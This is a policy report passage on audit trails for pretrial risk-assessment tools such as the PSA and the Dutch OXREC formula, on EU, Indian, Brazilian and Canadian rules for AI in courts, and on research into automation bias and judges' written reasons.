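**Validation and approval.** The audit trail must start before any arrest, recording who tested the tool, on what population and with what results, and which official approved it for which purpose. Without this record, nobody can show that a court is making detention decisions with a tool it approved only for setting supervision. A court can keep these facts in one register and link each case to it. Draft rules from the Supreme Court of India (2026) would require a similar register, listing each system's purpose, supplier, approval date, conditions, audits and incidents. The draft would also ban risk scoring in courts, so the Indian register would cover other kinds of AI.

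The audit trail must record the tool's **version, weights and cut-offs**. For the PSA, this means saving both the national scoring tables and the county's table of recommendations. In San Francisco, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney were among those who wrote the local table, according to the California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*.

Errors in a Dutch tool show why the audit trail should include the weights. Probation officers in the Netherlands use a formula called OXREC to estimate the risk of reoffending when they advise prosecutors and judges. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV), compared the software with the published formula. The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and it used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published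 0.571. The inspectors estimated from simulations that about 21 percent of cases would have been in a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the tool had worked as intended. In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the government gave a figure of 6 percent for violent reoffending. The probation services paused the tool in February 2026.

The inspectors dated the errors to the tool's introduction in 2018, using the program code, the design documents and the version-control system, which keeps old copies of the code. So the evidence had been available for about seven years before the inspectors examined it.

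For each fact the tool uses, the record should give the value, the source, how staff matched it to the defendant, who entered it and when. Staff should save a copy of the criminal-history entries they used, not just a link to the database, because the database may change later. If they correct a fact, the record should keep both the old and new values.

**Outputs.** The record needs both the raw totals and the results the judge saw. On the PSA's new-arrest scale, totals of seven and eight points both appear as a score of 5, so a reviewer who sees only the 5 can't tell how close the defendant was to a lower score. The record should also contain the recommendation before and after any upstream override.

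Saving every input and output would not let an outsider recalculate a COMPAS score, because the tool's weights are secret. A court could require the tool's developer to deposit a sealed copy of each version with a neutral expert, who would rerun disputed scores.

The audit trail must record when the report reached the judge, when she first opened it and when she decided. If she opened it at 9:10 and an officer corrected it at 9:15, she may have relied on the uncorrected score. If she opened it only after signing the order, reading it can't have influenced her decision, although a lawyer may have told her the score.

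The audit trail next records the judge's order and reasons, followed by any review or appeal. The last entries record whether the person came to court, whether police arrested them again, and which days they spent in jail. Without the jail dates, researchers might count someone who stayed in jail because they could not pay bail as a successful release.

### One hearing, recorded in full

For the 22-year-old shoplifter from the earlier examples, a full record of the hearing, with invented details, might look like this:

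| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approval | Judges of the county court approved the PSA on January 13, 2025, for setting release conditions only. Latest local validation: June 2025. |
| Version | PSA tables of 2020. County matrix version 7, in force since March 9, 2026; the chief judge signed the change. |
| Age and current charge | 22, from the booking sheet. Shoplifting, not violent. |
| Pending charge | Yes. Case 25-1187 in the state criminal-history file. Match: name and date of birth. |
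| Prior convictions | One misdemeanor, case 24-0310. Match: fingerprints. No felony or violent convictions. |
| Missed court dates | One, June 3, 2025, from the clerk's log. None older than two years. |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | None in the state file. |
| Entry and check | Officer 12 entered the facts on March 10, 2026, at 8:31. Officer 7 checked them at 8:40 and changed nothing. |
| Raw totals | Failure to appear 4, new arrest 7, new violent arrest 2. |
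| Displayed result | Scores 4 and 5, no violence flag, Level 4 supervision. |
| Upstream override | None. |
| Delivery | Report 1 reached the judge and both lawyers at 8:52. |
| First opened by the judge | 9:14. |
| Decision | 9:26. Release with Level 4 supervision, as recommended, on the basis of report 1. |
| Reasons | Missed a court date despite two text reminders. Clerk confirmed that case 25-1187 is open. Full text attached. |
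| Review | March 18: fingerprints show that case 25-1187 belongs to another man. Report 2: scores 4 and 3, Level 3. March 19: judge reduces supervision to Level 3. |
| Outcome | Attended every court date. No new arrest. One night in jail, before the hearing. Case closed June 2, 2026. |

Nearly all of this could come from software the court already uses. The extra work for staff is mainly noting how they matched each entry to the defendant and saving a copy of the entry.

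### Two errors that the record would expose

The pending charge belonged to a stranger with the same name and date of birth. The judge checked whether the case was open, which it was, but not whether it was the defendant's. The "match" entry shows that fingerprints linked him to the old conviction, but only a name and birth date linked him to the pending case. His lawyer could see that difference and ask for a fingerprint check. If the report had said only "pending charge: yes", the lawyer would have had little beyond her client's word that the case was not his.

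Staff can also use the correction to look for other reports affected by the same mistake, by searching for every report that used case 25-1187, including any earlier report on the shoplifter. They should also check reports on the man who actually faced that charge, since his score may have been too low.

The other error involves a cut-off. Suppose another man had a hearing on Friday, March 6, with the same facts and totals of 4, 7 and 2, and his report recommended Level 3. Under version 6 of the matrix, someone with a 4 for failure to appear needed a 6 for new arrest to reach Level 4. Version 7, which took effect the following Monday, lowered that cut-off to 5. An auditor who had only the scores would find two defendants with identical scores but different recommendations, and might suspect a software fault or discrimination. With the version numbers, the auditor can find the policy change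 and see who approved it, or discover that it was unauthorized.

Recording the version number also protects judges from a misleading count of overrides. Without it, a judge who ordered Level 3 for such defendants both before and after that weekend would appear to have started overriding the tool, although her practice had not changed.

### Making later changes visible

Someone may have a reason to alter the record. After the fingerprint check, for example, an employee might change the stored new-arrest score from 5 to 3 to make it look as though the judge had the right score all along. An append-only log guards against this by accepting new entries but not letting anyone edit or delete old ones. A correction is added as a new entry that refers to the mistaken one.

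An administrator with enough access might still get around that restriction, so the log also needs a way to reveal tampering. One method is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of text. In a chain, each entry's code is calculated from both the entry and the previous code, so changing an old entry also changes every code calculated after it.

In a simplified version, the starting code is 10. For each new entry, the system multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last two digits.

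| Entry | Original code | Code after someone changes the 5 to a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New-arrest score: 5 | 10 × 7 + 5 = 75 | 10 × 7 + 3 = 73 |
| 2. Level shown to the judge: 4 | 75 × 7 + 4 = 529, so 29 | 73 × 7 + 4 = 515, so 15 |
| 3. Level ordered: 4 | 29 × 7 + 4 = 207, so 07 | 15 × 7 + 4 = 109, so 09 |

If the employee changes the score but leaves the old codes in place, anyone who repeats the arithmetic will find that the first code should be 73. If he recalculates all three codes, the chain is consistent again but ends in 09. The court can catch this by sending the latest code to the prosecutor's and public defender's offices every evening, because both offices would have 07 on file.

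Two-digit codes would be too easy to fake. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which turns the full text of an entry into a 64-character code. The function is designed to make it infeasible to find a different text with the same code.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true. It would have preserved the stranger's pending charge just as it would a correct one. It also can't reveal a hearing that staff never logged, so an auditor should compare the log with the court calendar.

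The court should also divide the work so that no one person can make an error and hide it, a practice called separation of duties. The officer who enters a defendant's history should not be the only one to check it, the software supplier should not approve its own changes to the cut-offs, and whoever runs the tool should not be able to alter the log. A county with two pretrial officers can't divide the work this finely, but the state court administration could host its log.

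### Who may read it, and for how long

A defense lawyer needs her client's whole record, including the sources and the corrections. The prosecutor needs to see the report that went to the judge and any later changes to it. Researchers can usually work without names. The supplier may need error messages and version numbers to repair the software, but seldom needs anyone's criminal history. The Indian draft would limit each person to the data their job requires and have the courts review those limits every year. The log should also record who reads it, so the court can find out if an employee looks up a neighbor.

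The supplier's contract must allow outside access. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a guide to buying AI tools for criminal justice, recommends that contracts for high-risk tools give independent experts the right to audit the tools. Without such a term, a county might own the log but have no right to let an expert examine the software that produced it.

The minimum retention period under the reconstruction test is one year, which is too short for most purposes. The record should last at least until the case, any appeals and any sentence have ended and the deadline for a further challenge has passed. Some errors take much longer to discover. If the Dutch probation services had kept case records for only one year, by 2025 they could not have traced most of the people affected by the faulty formula.

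One workable retention schedule would have two stages. The court would keep the full record until the last deadline for a challenge, then remove the names. Scores, versions, decisions and outcomes would remain available for research. A different office would keep the list linking these records to names for perhaps ten more years, and could use it only to notify people about an error. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends automatic deletion where appropriate, but the software would need a way to suspend deletion while a challenge is pending.

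The usual way to allow deletion when nobody can erase the log is to keep the personal details in a separate file and put only the file's hash in the chain. The court can then delete the file without breaking the chain. The software should add a long random number to each file before calculating the hash, and delete that number along with the file. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry by guessing. For example, the PSA's new-arrest scale has only six possible scores, so a person could hash all six and see which matched.

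### What the draft standards cover

The main international standard in this area is ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it was still in final draft and that a companion European standard was out for comment. Both are meant to support the European Union's AI Act, which has its own logging requirements.

The version of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in late 2025, published in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), fits the bail record fairly well. It describes a log entry that can contain a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and a level of importance, and it gives a user's override as an example of an event. Entries should appear in the order the events happened, where technically feasible. Organizations must identify what they need to do to protect the log's integrity and confidentiality.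 They must also document how they chose which events to log and what the system does if the log runs out of space.

But the standard covers all kinds of AI systems, so each organization decides which events to record based on its own assessment of risk. A supplier could probably comply without recording whether staff had matched a pending charge by name or by fingerprint.

The companion standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is narrower than the reconstruction test. Under it, the logs must give "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" for an authority to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The shoplifter's case would pass, because the software added up the points correctly, even though the charge belonged to someone else. A court that buys a compliant product would still have to add fields for the sources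 of the inputs, what the judge saw and why she decided as she did.

The European draft is more helpful on retention. When a harm is irreversible, as time in jail is, the draft requires the organization to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

### Opening a report is not weighing it

The log records that the shoplifter's judge opened the report at 9:14, but not whether she read it. Fleming and Broaddus, writing for prison and jail staff, point out that audit logs usually record what a tool recommended and omit what the staff member considered before acting on it.

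Recording how long the report stayed on a judge's screen would not help much. A judge who knows the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) well may need only fifteen seconds, and another may leave the report open while she talks to a clerk. If anyone rewarded long viewing times, judges would learn to leave the report open.

Evidence of checking is more useful. When the clerk looked up case 25-1187 on the morning of the hearing, the court's case system could have logged the search. The judge's reasons mention the same check, so an auditor could compare the two. Requests for corrections and questions to the pretrial officer leave similar records. None of these records proves what the judge was thinking, and a judge who checked the paper file would leave no electronic record. An auditor should therefore ask about a missing search rather than treat it as proof of carelessness.

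### The danger to the defendant's privacy

A full audit trail gathers sensitive facts in one place. A COMPAS file may include interview answers about drug use, and a judge's reasons may mention a victim's address or a defendant's illness. The trail also preserves mistakes after they are corrected. If another person's charge was wrongly entered in a shoplifter's file, it will remain there as part of the correction, and a careless officer could copy it into the shoplifter's next assessment.

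The court can reduce these risks by storing less. Staff can save only the line of the criminal history that the tool used, instead of the whole printout, and replace names with code numbers in the main log. The court should also forbid officers from using the audit trail as a source of criminal history, so that every new assessment starts from current court records. If a judge later seals or expunges a conviction, staff should remove its details from the readable file and keep only a note that the score counted an entry that is no longer available. A later reviewer could then no longer check that part of the score, so the defendant should have a chance to copy the full record first.

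### The secrecy of a judge's deliberations

Judges traditionally keep their notes, drafts and conversations with law clerks private. That privacy lets a judge try out an argument, find it weak and change her mind before she decides. If lawyers could obtain a log of every document she opened and every sentence she deleted, the losing side would search it for signs of doubt. She might respond by printing the file and working on paper, which would leave the court with a worse record.

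The Indian draft shows how these aims can conflict. It would require yearly audits of every court AI system, but it would also ban AI uses that might compromise the confidentiality of deliberations. AI could not continuously monitor judges unless a law specifically authorized it. A simple list of times may not count as AI monitoring, but a judge could reasonably object to software that tracks how she reads a report.

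The parties also have a strong claim to know what the judge received. Like a laboratory result, a risk report comes from outside her chambers and may affect someone's liberty. A defense lawyer can't challenge it without knowing which version the judge had. This suggests that the court should log what enters the judge's chambers, such as reports and corrections, and what leaves, such as orders and reasons. It would not log her reading time, private notes or abandoned drafts.

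Recording when the judge first opened the report crosses that boundary, though a reviewer may need the time to tell which version she saw. The simplest solution is to print the report's number on the order, like "report 1" in the shoplifter's record. The judge then confirms which version she used when she signs, and nobody has to monitor her screen. If a court logs opening times, it could seal them and let a different judge release them only when the timing matters to an appeal.

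Interactive tools are harder to fit within this boundary. A judge might ask the software what the score would be without the pending charge. Her question is part of her deliberation, but the answer is a new output that could change her decision. The court should save both under seal, because an appeal court could not otherwise learn that she had seen a second score. This problem will arise far more often with generative tools, because a judge may type dozens of questions in a single case.

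## What do rules outside the United States require?

The European Union's AI Act will allow a criminal court to use an AI risk score, provided the tool keeps logs and the judge can reject its output. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft published for comment in June, would forbid all such scores. Brazil already forbids many of them. India's draft and Brazil's rules also require human review of court AI, but neither treats that review as a sufficient safeguard for crime predictions.

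### How a court's tool becomes high-risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every EU country. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, two of which are relevant to bail and sentencing. Point 6, on law enforcement, includes tools that assess the risk of a person offending or reoffending. Point 8, on the administration of justice, includes tools that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case.

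The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, classify a criminal court as both a judicial authority and a law enforcement authority. A tool that estimates recidivism is therefore high-risk under point 6, not just point 8, even if only judges see the result. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the final wording may differ from the draft.

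Suppliers can avoid the high-risk label for some tools listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act by showing that the tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task. This exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, meaning one that uses automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or likely behavior. Scoring a defendant's risk is profiling, so a court's risk tool does not qualify for the exemption.

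Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the high-risk label either, because under the draft human involvement has "no effect on the classification". For example, a tool that scores young suspects in police custody is high-risk even though officials weigh the score alongside other information and make the final decision themselves. This standard is close to whether a tool is relevant to the outcome, which is a broader test than the one in the Loomis case.

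The draft exempts some software that could cause serious mistakes. For example, it exempts as preparatory a system that gathers and sorts prior convictions and probation reports into a case file. If AI software had wrongly matched the stranger's pending charge to the shoplifter in the earlier example, the high-risk duties might not have applied to that step.

The European Commission partly closes this gap by treating connected AI components as one system when their joint output influences a decision. Software that feeds a matched record directly into the score would probably count as part of the risk tool, but software that only fills a folder for an officer to read probably would not.

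### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned a few uses of AI, including predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

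On the Commission's reading, this exception covers most tools a criminal court would use. Once a person is reasonably suspected or convicted of a crime, verifiable facts connect them to it, so the prediction no longer rests solely on a profile. The draft applies this reasoning to suspects in custody, prisoners and people seeking parole. The ban then applies mainly to predictions about people whom nobody yet has a factual reason to suspect.

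A defense lawyer could dispute that reading. The facts behind an arrest help show whether her client committed the crime he is charged with, but the tool predicts whether he will commit another. The PSA's new-arrest score, for example, is based entirely on the defendant's age and record, so she could argue that it is a prediction from a profile and that the arrest is only the reason he was scored.

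The Commission probably has the better reading of the Act as a whole. Annex III lists tools that predict reoffending as high-risk, and that entry would cover little if Article 5 already banned nearly all of them. But the lawyer is still right that strong evidence that someone committed a burglary does not make a forecast of his next crime more accurate.

### What the high-risk duties would add

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk tool to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the tool is working. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public square. Those logs must show when the system was in use, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for risk scores, and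 Article 12 does not specifically require a record of which report the judge saw.

Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the organization using the tool to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A court that applied only the minimum could delete the logs from the morning of the shoplifter's March 10 hearing on September 10. His case closed in June, but another defendant from that morning might still be waiting for trial. After the Dutch probation errors, a court would struggle to argue that six months suits the purpose of a tool that affects detention.

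Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 26 requires the court to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name, but the duty it imposes is modest. A supplier might try to meet it with an on-screen warning or a training session. A judge could know all about automation bias and still sign a wrong recommendation because she had no time to check the file. A defense lawyer might argue that a judge with thirty seconds per case lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. That argument would be promising because it concerns the conditions of the hearing rather than the judge's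 state of mind.

The Act is also stricter about facial recognition than about risk scores. In general, two competent people must separately confirm a match by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it. A judge can act on a risk score without a second person confirming it, and the Act does not require her to record why she accepted or rejected the score.

Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to give reasons. It lets a person ask the organization that used a high-risk tool for a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A defendant held in jail would easily meet both conditions.

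The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to a decision taken "on the basis of" the tool's output. Suppose the tool recommends release and the judge orders detention anyway. The court could argue that she did not base her decision on the output, so Article 86 does not apply. If that argument succeeds, defendants would be entitled to an explanation when a judge follows a harsh recommendation but not when she overrides a lenient one. New Jersey's rule has the opposite gap, since it requires reasons only when a judge departs from the recommendation.

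Other European law fills part of the gap. The European Court of Human Rights requires "relevant and sufficient" reasons for pretrial detention, whether or not a court uses a tool. A judge who detained a defendant against a tool's recommendation would therefore have to explain the detention, but she could leave out the recommendation. An auditor would then have no record of what she thought was wrong with the tool's advice.

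The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year moved them to December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it is unlikely to help defendants much before then. Public authorities may have longer to make high-risk systems already in use comply, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030.

### India's draft: AI may advise on a sentence but not on risk

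Regulation 20 of the Indian draft bans the use of AI "for Risk Scoring for any purpose in Court processes". The ban explicitly covers "the assessment of flight risk, prediction of recidivism, evaluation of bail eligibility" and judgments about whether parties or witnesses are credible. The draft defines risk scoring as giving a person a number or category meant to estimate the probability of future behavior.

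A separate clause bans using AI to predict, profile or infer an accused person's future conduct. Without it, a court might argue that a generative tool was allowed to write that a defendant "seems likely to abscond" because it had given no score.

The draft treats sentencing differently. It does not allow AI to perform the function of sentencing without what it calls a human in the loop, a person who must review the output and who keeps the final decision. The output is advisory, and the judge must evaluate it independently. These clauses seem to let AI suggest a sentence, as long as it does not predict what the defendant will do. A permitted tool might collect the sentences from similar past cases or work out the range that a statute allows, if the court had approved it for that purpose.

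The best argument for trusting human review of a proposed prison term but not of a risk score is that the prison term is easier to check. A judge can compare a proposed sentence with the statute and with earlier cases, but she can't tell from a defendant's file whether a 20 percent chance of reoffending should have been 10 percent, because that depends on what happened to thousands of other people.

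Despite the ban, the draft creates a presumption in favor of responsible AI adoption, and one of its headings is "Innovation over Restraint". It encourages courts to use AI for tasks such as scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research.

A draft from the Supreme Court of India would give the officer supervising a permitted AI system full discretion to accept, modify or reject its output without having to give reasons. Anyone using AI output in court would first have to take reasonable care to verify it. The responsible officer could skip this step only "for reasons to be recorded in writing", although certified administrative tools would be exempt.

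The American rules described earlier require reasons for departing from a recommendation or for reaching a particular result. This rule requires reasons for not checking the output, which is much closer to the behavior that defines automation bias. But a judge who glances at the output and considers it verified does not have to write anything. If she had to note what she checked, as in the shoplifter example, it would be harder to comply without checking.

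### The Indian register, audits and incident reports

Each Indian court would keep a register of its approved AI systems, including the impact assessment required before approval. The court could publish the register on its website, subject to confidentiality and security. Yearly audits would cover technical, legal and ethical questions.

Under the Indian rule, courts would have to conduct the audits in-house and could not share source code or data with any third party for an audit outside court premises. This would protect sensitive files but leave courts largely auditing themselves. An outside body such as the Dutch justice inspectorate can look for errors without worrying about embarrassing a colleague. The Indian wording may still allow an outside expert to do the audit inside the courthouse.

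The incident rules are stronger, and count any erroneous output that harms someone or creates a substantial risk of harm as an incident. The officer supervising the tool would have to immediately report any error, malfunction or bias with potential legal consequences. The secretariat that supports the court's AI committee would then start fixing the problem and share the lessons with other High Courts. If a records system in one state attached charges to the wrong people, courts elsewhere could check whether their systems did the same.

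The register describes systems and the incident database describes failures, so a lawyer could not use either as an audit trail to reconstruct one client's hearing. The draft does require courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists in a way that may affect their case. Someone harmed by a banned use could apply to the court that used the tool, and the AI committee could suspend the system.

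The public had until July 15, 2026 to comment on the draft. If adopted, the rules would take effect in the Supreme Court and in each High Court's area on a date set by the relevant chief justice, so the ban on risk scores could for a time apply in one state but not in a neighboring one.

### Brazil's narrower ban

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. It bans AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's personality traits, characteristics or behavior when the prediction is used as a ground for judicial decisions. The council's 2020 rules had only discouraged predictive models in criminal cases.

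The Brazilian ban is narrower than the Indian one because it does not name missed court dates. A tool like New York City's, which predicts only whether a defendant will return to court, might fall outside it. The Brazilian resolution also requires human review of AI results and lets judges change anything a system generates. Courts must register their AI projects on a national platform called Sinapses.

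### Would these rules cover a checklist?

All of these rules apply to AI, but most risk assessment tools are simple formulas, like the PSA's table of points. The Indian draft counts risk scoring only when an AI system does it, and defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions or other outputs from data. A court that wanted to keep a checklist could argue that the draft's risk-scoring rules don't cover it because a fixed table doesn't learn.

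But the same definition gives "algorithms, computational processes, and software" as examples, so a judge could read it broadly. The European definition is similarly unclear. It covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and the Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. The PSA's weights appear to come from a statistical analysis of past cases, so it is hard to say that people alone defined the rules.

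If checklists fall outside the definition, the ban could stop a court from using a carefully tested machine-learning model but let it keep using a cruder formula that nobody had tested on local defendants. Virginia's broader definition of a tool avoids this problem. A rule could also cover every tool that could affect the outcome, however simple, because whether a formula counts as AI matters little to a defendant it helped put in jail.

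### Which rules bind courts, and which require reasons?

The table leaves out laws that require judges to explain detention or other decisions whether or not they used a tool.

| Rules | Do they bind courts? | AI risk scores | Can the judge reject the output? | Must she explain the rejection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with the high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 | Allowed with safeguards | Yes | No |
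| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Yes, except the Supreme Federal Court | Banned for predicting crime or reoffending | Yes, for permitted AI | No specific duty |
| India, draft regulations | Only once a chief justice brings them into force | Banned | Yes, for permitted AI | No, but skipping verification requires reasons |

None of the three requires what this report calls a reasoned override. Brazil comes closest in practice because its constitution requires courts to give reasons for all their decisions. Those reasons must support the judgment, but they don't have to explain why the judge disagreed with the software.

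In December 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines on AI in courts and tribunals. They include principles on human oversight and auditability. UNESCO cannot impose them on any court, so they matter mainly as a model for countries writing their own rules.

Canada also has proposals but no law. Jacqueline So's *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (2026) quotes the Law Commission of Ontario's finding that no Canadian government had enacted laws or regulations on AI use by police or criminal courts. The commission, which advises on law reform, published its final report, *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), in October. CBA National Magazine's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that more than 1,400 people contributed views.

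The Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* lists a public AI registry, standardized risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body among the 29 recommendations in the commission's report. According to So, the commission also wants mandatory disclosure of AI use, continuous auditing and guarantees of judicial independence. It asks for more legal aid funding so that defense lawyers can respond when a case involves AI evidence. This funding may be as important as the registry, since a record is of little use to a defendant whose lawyer has no time or expert to examine it.

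These recommendations are not binding, and Ontario could not carry out all of them alone because the federal parliament makes Canada's criminal law, including the rules on bail and sentencing. But D'Andrea and Christian found no AI-enabled risk tools in use in Canadian criminal justice, so legislators can still set the rules before any court depends on one.

Courts can also require validation of risk tools under older laws that were not written for AI. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the federal prison service for using risk tools on an Indigenous prisoner without taking reasonable steps to check that they were accurate for Indigenous people. The court relied on a general duty in a 1992 statute to keep accurate information about prisoners. The case concerned decisions inside prisons rather than bail or sentencing.

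The United Kingdom also relies on general law. AI Justice Atlas' *United Kingdom*, part of an Oxford University guide to AI in criminal justice, reports that equality, data protection and police evidence laws may limit the use of AI in court. The country has no statute specifically for AI in criminal proceedings, although risk scores from a system called OASys inform bail and sentencing decisions in England and Wales.

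### The case for prohibition

One argument for a ban is that the tools are too biased and inaccurate to be used in deciding whether to imprison or release people. Legal Futures' *AI tools “too biased” for sentencing decisions* describes a report by experts who reached this conclusion and also warned that countries without the tools could come under pressure to adopt them to save money. A court that adopts a tool to save money is unlikely to pay for the extra time judges would need to check it.

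A ban is also easier to enforce than a duty of oversight. An auditor can check whether a case file contains a risk score, but even with a complete audit trail, it is much harder to tell whether a judge thought about the score before agreeing with it. Where scores are permitted, a court can have trained judges, working override buttons and full logs and still fail to catch most of the tool's errors.

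The argument is stronger because a wrong weight in a formula, like the one in the Dutch probation tool, affects everyone the tool scores, while a judge's bad habit affects only the people who appear before her. Defenders of the tools can reply that a faulty weight can at least be found and corrected, whereas updating software cannot make magistrates like those in Harris County agree with one another.

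The main objection to banning scores is that judges would still make predictions. Judges who set bail generally have to consider whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Without a tool, a judge predicts this from much the same facts and does not publish how she weighs them. In the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, most judges did worse than the tool, so a ban would have replaced the tool's mistakes with larger ones by judges.

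In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the PSA, and seeing the PSA did not clearly change outcomes, so a ban would have harmed defendants and the public very little. Whether a ban is wise therefore depends heavily on whether the tool predicts better than the judges who would use it, which a court cannot know until someone has tested the tool on local cases.

This supports a ban on secret or locally untested tools more strongly than a permanent ban on all tools. Researchers could use a tool to score old cases without showing the results to any judge, and a court could lift the ban if the tool did clearly better. The test would be imperfect because of the selective labels problem, but it would put no defendant at risk.

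Another compromise would allow a score to support release but never detention. This appeals to people who worry mainly about unnecessary jailing, and it resembles one reading of the Wisconsin rules. But high scores might still influence judges. If the defense lawyers in a courthouse always mention a low score, judges will soon notice when a lawyer doesn't mention the score, and may assume it was high.

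The Indian draft allows neither compromise. A chief justice could relax most of its other rules for a particular court or system, but no authority could relax the ban on risk scores. Even if research showed that a tool would let courts safely release many more people, the regulations would have to change before any judge could see its output. That would be a serious drawback in a country where most prisoners are awaiting trial. Supporters of the ban could answer that courts under pressure to clear their backlogs, especially, should not be able to grant themselves exceptions.

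## Do written reasons and other safeguards reduce automation bias?

People who expect to justify a decision tend to check more before they make it. In several laboratory experiments, this expectation made them less likely to make errors by relying on an automated aid. But most of the subjects were students using simulators, and the few experiments with judges tested other kinds of bias. Both groups of studies suggest that the timing of a judge's reasons matters, and so does which decisions she has to explain.

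### Answering for one's accuracy

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka measured the errors people make when they rely on an automated aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to gauges and map markers. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

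The aid still raised the average score from about 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation between this feeling and following false instructions was 0.66. The correlation does not show that the feeling caused the errors, but it suggests that making users feel more responsible for their decisions might reduce them.

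Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested that remedy in a 2000 study. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterward, and varied which part of it the students had to answer for. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as tracking a moving target, did not reduce these errors. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) quotes the researchers' description of accountability as "pressure to attend to more information". People seem to direct that extra attention to whatever they will have to explain, so a judge who answers mainly for how quickly she clears her list will probably focus on speed.

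A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable for their performance.

Professionals may respond less than students to being made accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because professionals already bring their own sense of responsibility to the task. Judges resemble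 the pilots more than the students in this respect, so a new duty would probably achieve less in court than the student results suggest.

Who reads the written reasons also matters. Wilkins cites a review which found that accountability usually works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. An elected bail judge knows her voters fairly well. They hear about the released defendant who commits a robbery, but never about the detained one who would have come to court. If she writes for them, she may look for a reason to detain instead of checking the score. She would have a stronger incentive to check it if she were writing for a reviewing judge whose leanings she couldn't predict.

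According to Wilkins, nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because most of the experiments were short. A student who spends an hour at a simulator and expects one interview afterward is in a very different position from a judge who has already filled in thousands of forms.

### Judges who wrote before deciding

The most relevant experiments with judges come from China and did not involve software. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave serving judges a case with information meant to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by this information than judges who decided without writing reasons first.

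In a second experiment, Liu made judges wait and deliberate instead of writing, and found a similar benefit. Slowing down may therefore account for much of the effect. A compulsory pause also takes less work than a written explanation, but it leaves no explanation for a reviewer to read. In a third experiment, judges left the writing to someone else, as they might to a law clerk, and this reinforced their biases.

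These results support putting the reasons box above the decision box. Reasons written days after the hearing, as in New Jersey's C.W. case, come too late to influence the original order. Many court forms have a milder version of this problem because the judge ticks the outcome before explaining it.

It is less clear that writing reasons would weaken the influence of a wrong score. A judge who tries to write down why she is being harsh may notice that she has no better reason than disliking the defendant. But "the defendant scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest" looks like a good reason, and writing it down gives her no cause to doubt it. The exercise could expose a mistake only if she wrote about the facts behind the score, such as a pending charge.

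Judges can also write sound-looking reasons for a biased decision. In further experiments with Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*) found that those influenced by improper factors could justify the result with a range of legal techniques. A reviewer who reads only the reasons may therefore miss the bias.

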